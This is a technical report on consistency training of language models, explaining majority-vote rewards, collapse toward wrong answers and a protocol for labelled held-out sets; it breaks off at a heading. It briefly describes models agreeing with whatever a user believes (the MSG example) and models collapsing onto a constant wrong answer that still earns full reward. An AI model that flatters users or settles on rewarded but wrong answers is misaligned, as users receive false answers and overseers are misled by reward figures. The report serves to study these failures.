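# Measuring consistency and accuracy separately when language models are trained to be consistent

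## What is consistency training, and how are consistency and accuracy measured?

Consistency training is a family of methods for training a language model to give answers that agree with one another. A model may give different answers when the same question is repeated, reworded or translated, and consistency training pushes it toward giving one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines it as any training that encourages similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples, without requiring labelled targets. The methods are cheap and easy to scale because nobody has to supply correct answers, but this also means that nothing in the training checks whether the model's answers are right.

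A model can become more consistent by getting more questions right, because correct answers to the same question agree, or by repeatedly giving the same wrong answer to a question. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring consistency and accuracy separately.

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. In this report, consistency means agreement among a model's answers to the same question when the question is asked repeatedly, reworded or translated. Coherence means consistency across different but logically related questions. For example, the probabilities a model gives for rain and no rain tomorrow should sum to one.

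### How a model answers and how a reward changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training, including any working before the final result.

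In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several rollouts for a question and gives each one a numerical reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities, to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on a gold label, a reference answer accepted as ground truth. Majority-vote training instead uses a pseudo-label, an answer that the model produced and the program treats as correct.

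For example, the experiments in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) include this question: how many positive perfect squares less than 2023 are divisible by 5? The gold label is 8 (the squares of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40). Suppose the model produces eight rollouts, and five give the answer 8, two give 44 and one gives 9.

1. The program extracts the final answers and counts them. The answer 8 has the most votes, so it becomes the pseudo-label.
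2. Each of the five rollouts that ended in 8 earns a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the average reward of the other seven rollouts. A rollout ending in 8 scores 1 − 4/7, or about +0.43. A rollout ending in 44 or 9 scores 0 − 5/7, or about −0.71.
4. The update makes the tokens in the positive-scoring rollouts more likely and those in the negative-scoring ones less likely. Training moves on to other questions, and the changed model casts the next votes.

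Shafayat and colleagues ran this loop with 16 questions per update and 32 rollouts per question.

Now suppose that five rollouts had ended in 44 and only two in 8. Every number in the calculation stays the same, but the update makes 44 more likely. And if all eight rollouts agree, each reward equals the average of the others, so the vote gives no further push in any direction, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. (He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated updates of this kind concentrate a model's probability on a single answer.)

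### The main forms of consistency training

The loop above trains the model with a majority-vote reward, which is 1 for each rollout whose answer matches the most frequent answer in its group and 0 otherwise. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, without showing the model the answers.

An older and simpler approach is to fine-tune the model on its own solutions that reach its most frequent answer. If most of its attempts at the squares problem end in 8, it trains on the worked solutions from those attempts. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compare this with their own variant, which trains the model to prefer a solution whose answer got the most votes over one whose answer got the fewest. In their main mathematics experiments, they discard questions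 on which the leading answer gets less than half the votes.

Other methods train a model to give the same answer when a prompt is reworded. In an example from Africa and Mani, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and in the altered prompt a user wrongly suggests that it is 14. Training then teaches the model to answer the altered prompt as it answered the plain one. The model therefore learns to resist the misleading hint if its original answer was 7, but to repeat its own error if its original answer was wrong.

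It is also possible to search for a mutually coherent set of labels across a whole collection of questions, and then train on that set. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this for claims such as "this solution to the pencil problem is correct", each of which needs the label True or False. Their score for a candidate set of labels is

U = α · P − I

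where P adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label after seeing all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Two different answers to one arithmetic problem, both labelled True, count as a contradiction.

Finally, some methods adjust probabilities to make them logically consistent. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5, the simplest repair is to divide both by their sum, which gives 0.58 and 0.42. Zhu and Yan (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, train a second network to extract probabilities from the model's internal representations, under the constraint that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) instead trains the language model itself, using an adversary that searches for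 violations.

### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of questions on which the model's answer matches the gold label. If the model's answer to the same question can vary randomly, we have to specify which answer we mean.

Maj@1 is accuracy on a single sample. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing several samples per question and averaging, and many papers call it pass@1, or avg@32 when they average over 32 samples. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples. In the squares example, a single draw from the eight rollouts is right with probability 5/8, while the majority answer is right. When the majority answers to the training questions are used as pseudo-labels, maj@k on those questions is the pseudo-label accuracy, the fraction of training questions whose pseudo-label matches the gold label.

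Voting often improves accuracy considerably. Prasad and colleagues report that an untrained Llama-3 8B model solved 41.17% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when it gave one answer to each, and 51.80% when it took the most common of eight answers. The single answer came from always choosing the most likely next token, which is not quite the same as a random sample. They attribute the improvement to mistakes often being random, so that wrong answers tend to differ from each other while correct ones agree. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between an answer's share of the vote and its accuracy.

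By the same reasoning, voting should lower accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its maj@1 on that question is 30%, but its maj@k falls toward zero as k grows, because a larger vote is more likely to select that wrong answer.

### Measuring consistency

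One simple measure is majority share, the fraction of answers to a question that match the most frequent one. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) applies it to reworded prompts and writes it as

C = max n(y) / N

where n(y) is the number of times answer y appears and N is the number of valid prompt variants. For the eight rollouts above, C is 5/8, or 0.625. Majority share has a floor that depends on the question. It can't drop below one half when the only possible answers are yes and no, so 0.6 means something quite different there than it does on an open-ended sum.

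Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all possible pairs of answers that match. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs. The five 8s make ten matching pairs and the two 44s make one more, so pairwise agreement is 11/28, or 0.39. This measure also works for free text, where there may be no obvious majority answer. Two free-text answers rarely match word for word, so researchers need a way to score whether they are similar. Novikova and colleagues describe a shift from matching words to matching meanings.

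Both figures depend on how the answers were generated. Novikova and colleagues distinguish between rewording the input and sampling repeatedly on the same input. They warn that sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, can make a model look less consistent than it is in normal use. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

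Researchers usually measure coherence by the size of a logical violation. For an event and its negation, this is how far the two probabilities are from summing to one. If a model gives 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the violation is 0.2. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a negation violation of 0.064 for Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the violation was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probability in words or figures, and 0.293 when the researchers read the probability off the first token of its answer. The measured violation for the same model on the same questions can therefore more than double depending on how researchers obtain its probabilities.

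When many events are involved, adding up the probabilities is not enough, so Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by how much money a bettor could make from the model. Suppose the model treats its probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. If it gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain 50%, a bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the weather. The bettor is guaranteed a profit of 20 cents, an arrangement called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest such profit available across a set of related events drawn from stock returns.

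None of these measures uses a gold label. This makes them easy to compute, but it also lets a model score perfectly even when its answers are wrong.

### The model that answers "1" to everything

Three imaginary models each answer ten questions, eight times per question. The gold labels are 8, 7, 3, 12, 45, 20, 6, 100, 15 and 1. The first model is always right. The second is right six times out of eight on every question, and its two wrong answers differ from each other. The third answers "1" to every question.

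| Model | maj@1 | maj@8 | Majority share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unsteady | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Always "1" | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, at least where each question has one right answer, but a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. On nine of the ten questions, every pair of answers from the constant model is a wrong agreement, meaning two identical wrong answers to the same question. Its average majority-vote reward is still 1, the highest possible, while the unsteady model averages 0.75 even though its majority vote is right on every question. A trainer who looked only at the reward would therefore pick the constant model.

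Real training runs have produced this model. Shafayat and colleagues found that after 1,200 updates with majority-vote rewards, their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answered every prompt with a boxed 1, surrounded by scraps of unrelated text. This is an extreme case of collapse, the stage of training at which consistency keeps rising while accuracy falls sharply. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that, while training on science questions, correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a problem about a spinning wheel after reaching the correct expression in its working. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so all of them earned full reward.

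A forecaster can also pass coherence checks without knowing anything about the events. One who gives every event a probability of 0.5 never violates the negation rule, because the probabilities of an event and its negation always sum to one. More demanding checks would catch this forecaster (three mutually exclusive outcomes at 0.5 each sum to 1.5), but forecasts that pass more checks can still be inaccurate. The search used by Wen and colleagues has a similar problem, because giving every claim the same label makes each label easy to predict from the rest. They penalize contradictions to prevent that solution.

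People can also be consistent but often wrong. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples, where guessing would be about 50% accurate.

### Why people want consistent models anyway

Some reasons for wanting consistency have little to do with accuracy. A patient who asks twice about a drug interaction and gets two different answers has a problem even before anyone works out which answer is correct. Novikova and colleagues say conflicting answers are particularly harmful in medicine, law and finance. Another reason is fairness. *Position* (2026), which calls for making self-consistency a training target, notes that models respond differently depending on a user's apparent race, gender or social class, and that for some questions these should make no difference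 to the answer. Some uses call for variety instead, such as brainstorming names for a boat.

The other advantage of consistency training is that it can use agreement when gold labels aren't available. Conventional reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a reference answer or an automatic checker, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that this limits training to tasks that have one. Labels are expensive, and He and colleagues expect reliable ones to become increasingly infeasible to obtain as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields. A forecast may not have a gold label yet because the event hasn't happened.

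Early results suggested that agreement might make up for missing labels. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 questions using only its own majority votes and no labels, its single-sample accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. They know that accuracy rose along with agreement because AIME 2024 has an answer key.

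## Why can training raise consistency without raising accuracy?

As in the squares example, a majority-vote update strengthens the leading answer whether or not it is right. He et al. work out how large this effect is and where repeated updates lead.

### What one update does

In their analysis, each update tries to raise the average reward without changing the model too much. It maximizes

average reward − β · D

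where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the updated model's probabilities are from those of a reference model. The number β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, while a small β lets the reward dominate. When He and colleagues chain updates together, the reference for each one is the model as it stood just before that update.

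This problem has an exact solution. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, its probability afterwards is

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Training multiplies the odds of giving the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), a factor that doesn't depend on the gold label.

If β = 1, the factor is e, or about 2.72. Suppose that on some question a wrong answer has probability 40%, the correct answer has 30%, and other answers share the remaining 30%. With enough rollouts, the wrong answer wins the vote. One full update raises its probability to (0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or 64%, and lowers the correct answer's to 18%. After two updates the probabilities are 83% and 8%, and after three they are 93% and 3%. If the correct answer had started at 40% instead, three updates would have raised it to 93%.

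The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the leading answer is right before training. Suppose two models each train on ten questions. On every question the leading answer starts at 40%, and where that answer is wrong, the correct one starts at 30%. Model A's leading answer is right on six questions and model B's on three.

| Full updates | Probability of leading answer, both models | Model A, maj@1 | Model B, maj@1 |
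|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| 1 | 64% | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 83% | 53% | 31% |
| Limit | 100% | 60% | 30% |

Measuring consistency alone would not distinguish these two models. In the limit, each model always gives the answer that was most common before training, so its single-sample accuracy equals its original majority-vote accuracy. That can be a large and useful gain, but the model hasn't learned to solve any question that the vote got wrong.

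He and colleagues call this process sharpening. Training a model on its own answers doesn't always cause it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows that if a model trains once on answers drawn exactly from its own probabilities, the expected change is zero, because those probabilities already fit the data. Ordinary self-training causes sharpening because the software discards unlikely tokens when sampling and the model trains on each answer more than once. When the researchers removed both causes, the spread of the model's probabilities stayed constant. Removing them wouldn't be enough to prevent sharpening with a majority-vote reward, since the reward itself favours the most common answer.

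### The convergence theorem

The theorem of He and colleagues covers what happens when these updates continue indefinitely. It has two assumptions:

- **Stable majority.** The answer that wins the first vote also wins every later vote.
- **Effective learning.** Every update raises that answer's probability.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1. The model can still reach that answer by different routes, in the same relative proportions as before training, but it stops giving any other answer.

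In the theorem, each update multiplies the remaining gap by e^(−1/β), which is about 0.37 when β = 1. The proof shows that this rate applies only if every update reaches the optimum, whereas real training takes a single step toward it. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the gap would eventually shrink by only about 6% per update, though training would end in the same place. The proof also requires slightly more than the second assumption. Each step must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance, because gains that keep getting smaller could stall before reaching 1.

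*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier stated a similar result, which it calls model collapse. According to its proposition, training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the model ends up being rewarded for it. However, the reward goes to the most frequent answer in a sample, while the proposition's conclusion is about the most likely answer under the model, and the two can differ when the sample is small.

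He and colleagues checked the theorem by training on one mathematics problem at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per update. On all four problems they tried, the same answer remained the most common for all 50 updates. Its share began between 7% and 15% and finished between 98.5% and 99.8%. The "majority" answer therefore doesn't need to start anywhere near a majority, since an answer that began at about 7% took over because each alternative was even rarer.

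This result depends mostly on the stable-majority assumption. If the same answer wins every vote and becomes more likely each time, it isn't surprising that the model ends up giving only that answer. The assumption is plausible when a model trains on one problem, but in practice it trains on many problems with one shared set of parameters, so an update on one problem can change the answers to another. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 updates of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as the researchers would have expected from sampling noise.

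He and colleagues found both effects in a related experiment. They trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding rollouts that the model itself considered likely. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. But when they trained on six problems where the rewarded rollouts were mostly wrong, the model began to solve two problems it had never trained on.

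*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that sharpening, which concentrates probability on each question's existing leading answer, can't in expectation turn a wrong majority into a correct one. Sharpening alone could raise maj@1, but a clear rise in majority-vote accuracy (maj@k) would need something more. In the paper's tests, the Canon method raised the average vote share on one competition benchmark from 0.68 to 0.81 and majority-vote accuracy on four hard benchmarks by 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points. On every benchmark, more majorities changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, although the counts were small. Checking for such changes requires gold labels.

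### Two ways for a majority vote to be wrong

In the worked example, the wrong answer won because it was the model's most probable answer. A wrong answer can also win by chance in a small sample, even when the model's most probable answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. Population-majority bias occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and finite-rollout variation occurs when the sampled vote picks a different answer from the most probable one.

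For their mathematics they assume that each question has only two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled vote differs from the most probable answer. Then the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is

U = (1 − B) · V + B · (1 − V)

U equals V when the model prefers the right answer and 1 − V when it prefers the wrong one. Sampling noise is therefore the only source of error in the first case and the only source of correct pseudo-labels in the second.

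Now let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is correct and m the number of rollouts. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, and it shrinks faster the further ρ is from one half. Here is what it implies for a question the model answers correctly 70% of the time and one it answers correctly 30% of the time.

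| Rollouts | Chance of a wrong pseudo-label, ρ = 0.7 | Chance of a wrong pseudo-label, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| 33 | at most 7% | at least 93% |
| 101 | at most 0.03% | at least 99.97% |

The bound is loose for small samples. With nine rollouts, the actual figures are about 10% and 90%. Even so, extra rollouts make the pseudo-label for the second question more likely to be wrong. Across a training set, the error rate of the pseudo-labels approaches the fraction of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, and more sampling doesn't reduce that fraction. With more than two possible answers, the formulas no longer hold exactly, because a vote that misses one wrong answer may land on another, but more sampling still only identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably.

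The results of Wang and colleagues' own training method fit this account. The method makes gentler updates on questions with close votes, which are most exposed to sampling noise. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it still collapsed on AIME 2025 with the two models that started below 1% accuracy there. With one of these models, the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong throughout training while the vote became nearly unanimous. Gentler updates on close votes couldn't fix this because close votes weren't the cause.

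### Why the model's outputs can't reveal a wrong majority

Wang and colleagues say that population-majority bias is "generally unidentifiable without external supervision". They don't prove this as a theorem, but an example shows the reason. Suppose a model answers yes 70% of the time to a question that nobody has settled. The rollouts, the vote share and the token probabilities are the same whether the true answer is yes or no. Any score computed from them is therefore also the same, so it can't show whether the majority is right.

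Agreement can carry information about accuracy, since Prasad and colleagues found a strong correlation between vote share and accuracy. But they needed an answer key to find it, and a correlation measured on one model and one set of questions may not hold elsewhere. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in models whose parameters stayed fixed. With reasoning on, two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. A higher probability on a model's answer could predict correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. Without labels, a trainer wouldn't know which of these situations they were in.

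The same difficulty applies to subtler signals. Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding solutions whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, this measure averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But a model that reasons steadily toward a wrong answer would also score well, and gold labels were again needed to show that such cases were uncommon.

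This is the main argument for keeping some gold labels even when the training doesn't use them. If the labelled questions resemble the training questions, the fraction of labelled questions that a large vote gets wrong estimates how often the model's preferred answer is wrong. External supervision can also come from sources other than human labels. He et al. use an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a short program can check any proposed solution. Computer code and formal proofs can be checked in similar ways, but answers to most questions can't.

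### The case for training on consistency anyway

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train directly for consistency because many failures can't be seen in a single answer. In one of their examples, a model agrees when one user asks it to confirm that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe, and also when another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful. Someone grading either conversation alone might not notice a problem, but the two together show that the model is going along with whatever the user believes. They propose scoring groups of answers jointly, for instance 0 if two answers are compatible and −1 if they aren't, and training the model to raise that score.

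This is a good argument for measuring consistency. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, with no need for a gold label. Comparing related questions can also expose errors that repeated sampling would miss. Take the earlier question about positive perfect squares less than 2023, and suppose a model always gives these answers:

- There are 44 such squares.
- 44 of them are divisible by 5.
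- 36 of them are not divisible by 5.

The model gives the same answers when the questions are repeated, but 44 and 36 don't add up to 44, so at least one answer must be wrong. Changing any one of the three answers could fix the sum. The correct fix is to change the second answer to 8, but changing the first to 80 or the third to 0 would also satisfy the constraint. One of the training procedures that Pres and colleagues describe looks for the consistent set of answers closest to the model's current ones. If the model is confident about both 44s and less sure about the 36, the closest set may be the one that changes the 36 to 0, which would mean that every square is divisible by 5.

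The paper doesn't directly discuss answers that agree and are wrong, but one of its examples illustrates the risk. In this hypothetical example, a model is taught that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, then trained to reject every statement that contradicts this. The claim is false, because Meiji died in 1912 and Hirohito reigned from 1926 to 1989. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have to deny that Hirohito was emperor. It would be more consistent than a model that had only memorized the false sentence, but it would give more wrong answers.

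They come closest to the problem when they warn about "degenerate fixed points", where a model scores well on consistency while giving unhelpful or undesirable answers. Their example is a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They suggest two remedies, which might also defend against consistent error.

One remedy is to combine consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. This would discourage evasive answers but not specific wrong ones, since "44" is as specific as "8". Ordinary training could well improve accuracy if it includes correct answers to similar questions, but the improvement would then come from those gold labels. Pres and colleagues also caution against treating human feedback as a gold standard.

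The other remedy is to penalize the model for drifting too far from its original state, which limits how far the model moves but doesn't affect which answer it moves toward. Under He and colleagues' formula, if the reference is always the original model, training can make at most one full update. With β = 1, the wrong answer in the worked example therefore stops at 64% instead of approaching 100%. That is an improvement, but the correct answer still falls from 30% to 18%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the wrong answer goes above 99.9%. With a much stronger one, β = 10, it rises only to 42%, but a correct answer that started in the same position would also rise only to 42%.

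Experiments by He and colleagues support this. They varied the strength of this penalty and three other settings for five kinds of reward based on the model's own outputs. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all the settings they tried. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they don't settle what would happen with the broader constraints that Pres and colleagues have in mind.

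Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training may reduce accuracy somewhat, and they describe when it helps and when it harms as an open empirical question. They also say that they don't want models to be perfectly consistent. In a case study on training a model to state how likely it is to answer a question correctly, they find that the model's outputs aren't enough. Someone has to compare its stated probability with how often its answers are right, and they note that the model can't work this out without an external source of ground truth.

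## How should a labelled subset be held out, and what should be logged against it?

Gold labels have three uses in an experiment on consistency training. They can show when to stop training, how accurate the finished model is, and how often the pseudo-labels are wrong. Each use needs its own questions:

- The stopping set contains questions the model never trains on. The trainer measures accuracy on them at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and uses the results to choose one.
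- The test set also contains questions the model never trains on. The trainer uses it only after choosing a checkpoint.
- The audit set contains training questions whose gold labels the trainer has but keeps out of the reward. The model trains on these questions with pseudo-labels, as it does on all the others.

If the stopping set also serves as the test set, the reported accuracy will be too high. Suppose a trainer saves 20 equally accurate checkpoints and measures them all on the same 174 questions, and that for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions. The highest-scoring checkpoint will, by chance, score on average about 4.5 points above its real accuracy. A separate test set removes this bias because the checkpoint wasn't chosen for its score on those questions.

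The same bias arises when someone reads the peak of an accuracy curve off the test benchmarks. Shafayat and colleagues do this when they report that majority-vote training roughly doubled accuracy at its peak. Chance gains of a few points can't explain a doubling, but they could affect a comparison between that peak and the peak of a run trained on gold labels.

The audit set can't replace the test set, because the model has trained on the audit questions. He et al. picked 32 training problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 updates with majority-vote rewards, every pseudo-label on these problems was wrong, yet accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved. Someone who saw only the audit would have thought the training was failing, and the benchmark scores wouldn't have revealed the wrong labels.

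The audit labels also mustn't influence training. If the trainer uses them to remove questions with wrong pseudo-labels, pseudo-label accuracy will be higher on the remaining audit questions than on the unlabelled training questions, so the audit will overestimate accuracy on the unlabelled questions, which it is meant to estimate.

### The protocol

1. Remove duplicates before splitting the questions, including near-duplicates. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the researchers compared their 134 hardest test problems with about 29,000 training problems. One appeared word for word and two more overlapped heavily. Dropping all three didn't materially change their result.
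2. Draw all three sets at random from the same pool as the training questions, since a labelled set that is easier than the target questions can give a misleading picture.
3. Fix the prompt, the sampling temperature, the number of samples and the rule for extracting final answers. Count an answer that the program can't extract as wrong.
4. Measure the starting model under exactly these settings.
5. At each checkpoint, sample answers to every stopping and audit question, and log the quantities described below.
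6. Choose a checkpoint by a rule written down before training, and apply the same rule to every comparison run.
7. Measure the starting model and each chosen checkpoint on the test set.

Step 3 matters because a model can change how it formats answers during training. Shafayat and colleagues took votes only among rollouts with an extractable answer and skipped questions that had none. That is reasonable for computing a reward, but an accuracy figure computed the same way would leave out the rollouts without an extractable answer. In the majority-vote run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the share of extractable answers fell from 84% at update 8 to 75% at update 20.

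In step 5, the audit needs its own sampling pass because ordinary training reaches the audit questions too rarely. DAPO, the collection of competition mathematics problems that Shafayat and colleagues used, has 17,398 problems. At 16 questions per update, one pass through it takes almost 1,100 updates. If 1% of the problems were audit questions, one would come up about every six updates. (Academic experiments often avoid this difficulty because their training sets are fully labelled, so the researchers can audit every batch.)

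### What to log on the audit set

He and colleagues define four quantities. Suppose there are M audit questions with N rollouts each. For question i, let g be the gold label, m the majority answer, and a the answer given by rollout j. 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Pseudo-label accuracy = (1/M) · Σᵢ 1(m = g)

Gold reward = (1/MN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(a = g)

Majority-vote reward = (1/MN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(a = m)

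Reward accuracy = (1/MN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(the rollout's majority-vote reward equals its gold reward)

Gold reward is the model's maj@1 on the audit questions, and majority-vote reward is its average majority share. Pseudo-label accuracy and reward accuracy can differ a lot, because the first is measured over questions and the second over rollouts.

When the majority answer is right, every rollout gets the reward it would have got from the gold label, so reward accuracy on that question is 1. When the majority is wrong, rollouts that give the majority answer get 1 and should get 0, and correct rollouts get 0 and should get 1. But any rollout with some other wrong answer gets 0, as it should. He and colleagues call these agreements "lucky hits". If v is the share of rollouts with the wrong majority answer and c is the share with the correct answer, then reward accuracy on the question is 1 − v − c.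 (Their own example of a lucky hit is a correct rollout outvoted by a wrong majority, but under their formula that counts as a mismatch.)

The table shows four possible sets of rollouts for the squares problem, whose gold label is 8.

| Eight rollouts | Pseudo-label | Gold reward | Majority-vote reward | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 8s, two 44s, one 9 | Right | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
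| Two 44s, one 8, five different wrong answers | Wrong | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Five 44s, two 8s, one 9 | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Eight 44s | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reward accuracy can therefore be high on hard questions because the model's wrong answers are scattered. If half the training questions matched the first row and half matched the second, reward accuracy would be 81% with 50% of the pseudo-labels right. As the model settled on one answer to each question, reward accuracy would fall to 50% even if no pseudo-label changed. Reward accuracy should be read alongside pseudo-label accuracy, because a fall in reward accuracy alone doesn't show that the votes are getting worse.

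He and colleagues count a model as collapsed once its reward accuracy drops below 1%. By the formula, this means almost all the pseudo-labels are wrong and almost no rollouts give a wrong answer different from the majority's. Reward accuracy can't be calculated without gold labels, although they describe this measure as needing none.

The gap between majority-vote reward and gold reward is also useful to log. It is zero on questions where the majority answer is right and v − c where it is wrong. This difference can't be negative, because no answer is more common than the majority answer. The gap therefore grows when the model moves toward its wrong majority answers.

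*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tracks this gap in two runs that started from the same model and saw the same questions at every update. The gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run with majority-vote rewards and stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run with gold rewards. Rising agreement wouldn't have distinguished the two runs, because the majority-vote reward rose almost as fast in the gold run.

Some warning signs, such as answer length and the divergence between the current model's probabilities and the starting model's, need no labels. Shafayat and colleagues saw this divergence rise sharply when accuracy began to fall. These signs can be a reason to check the labelled sets between scheduled checkpoints.

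### How many labelled questions are enough?

If a model answers each of n questions once and is right on a fraction p of them, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, to decide when to stop training. With accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/174), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 7.4 points on either side, so a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 43% to 57%.

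Sampling more answers per question reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which questions happen to be in the set. Suppose the questions range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves. With 174 questions, the standard error falls from 3.8 points with one answer per question to 2.3 with 32. It would still be 2.2 with unlimited answers, and only adding questions could reduce it further.

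Most decisions in an experiment depend on differences, such as whether one checkpoint is better than another. Differences are easier to measure if both models answer the same questions. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 87 of the 174 questions right and a later one gets 97, a difference of 5.7 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.3 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

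Now suppose the two checkpoints answered the same 174 questions. The later one got 14 right that the earlier one got wrong, and the earlier one got 4 right that the later one got wrong. The other 156 questions contribute nothing to the difference. If b and c are the two counts of changed questions, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is 2.4 points. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 1 point to about 10, so the later checkpoint is probably better, although the size of the improvement is still very uncertain.

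The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for models with accuracy near 50%. The last column assumes that one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions.

| Questions | One model's accuracy | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±25 points | ±11 points |
| 174 | ±7.4 points | ±10.5 points | ±4.7 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points | ±2.8 points |
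| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points | ±2.0 points |

One year's AIME has 30 questions, so even a paired comparison on it can miss large differences. With enough pairs, the margin of error becomes very small. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compares its gold and majority-vote runs on 3,840 pairs of training questions and finds an accuracy difference of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.6.

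The stopping set can be fairly small because its main purpose is to detect a large fall in accuracy. With 174 questions, a trainer can't reliably tell which of two checkpoints is better if they are 2 points apart, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only 2 points. A fall of 20 points would be obvious. The test set should be larger because the published result depends on it. With 1,000 labels, for example, a trainer might use 200 for stopping, 200 for the audit and 600 for the test. The standard error near 50% accuracy would then be about 3.5 points on each of the two smaller sets and 2 points on the test set.

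The results of Shafayat and colleagues support using a small stopping set. When they trained on DAPO with majority-vote rewards, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at nearly the same update on every held-out set they checked. They used the 1% sample to pick a stopping point, and accuracy on the other sets was close to its best at that point. All of these sets contained competition mathematics problems, so it isn't clear that a mathematics set would give the right stopping point for other subjects, such as medicine.

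### Comparison runs

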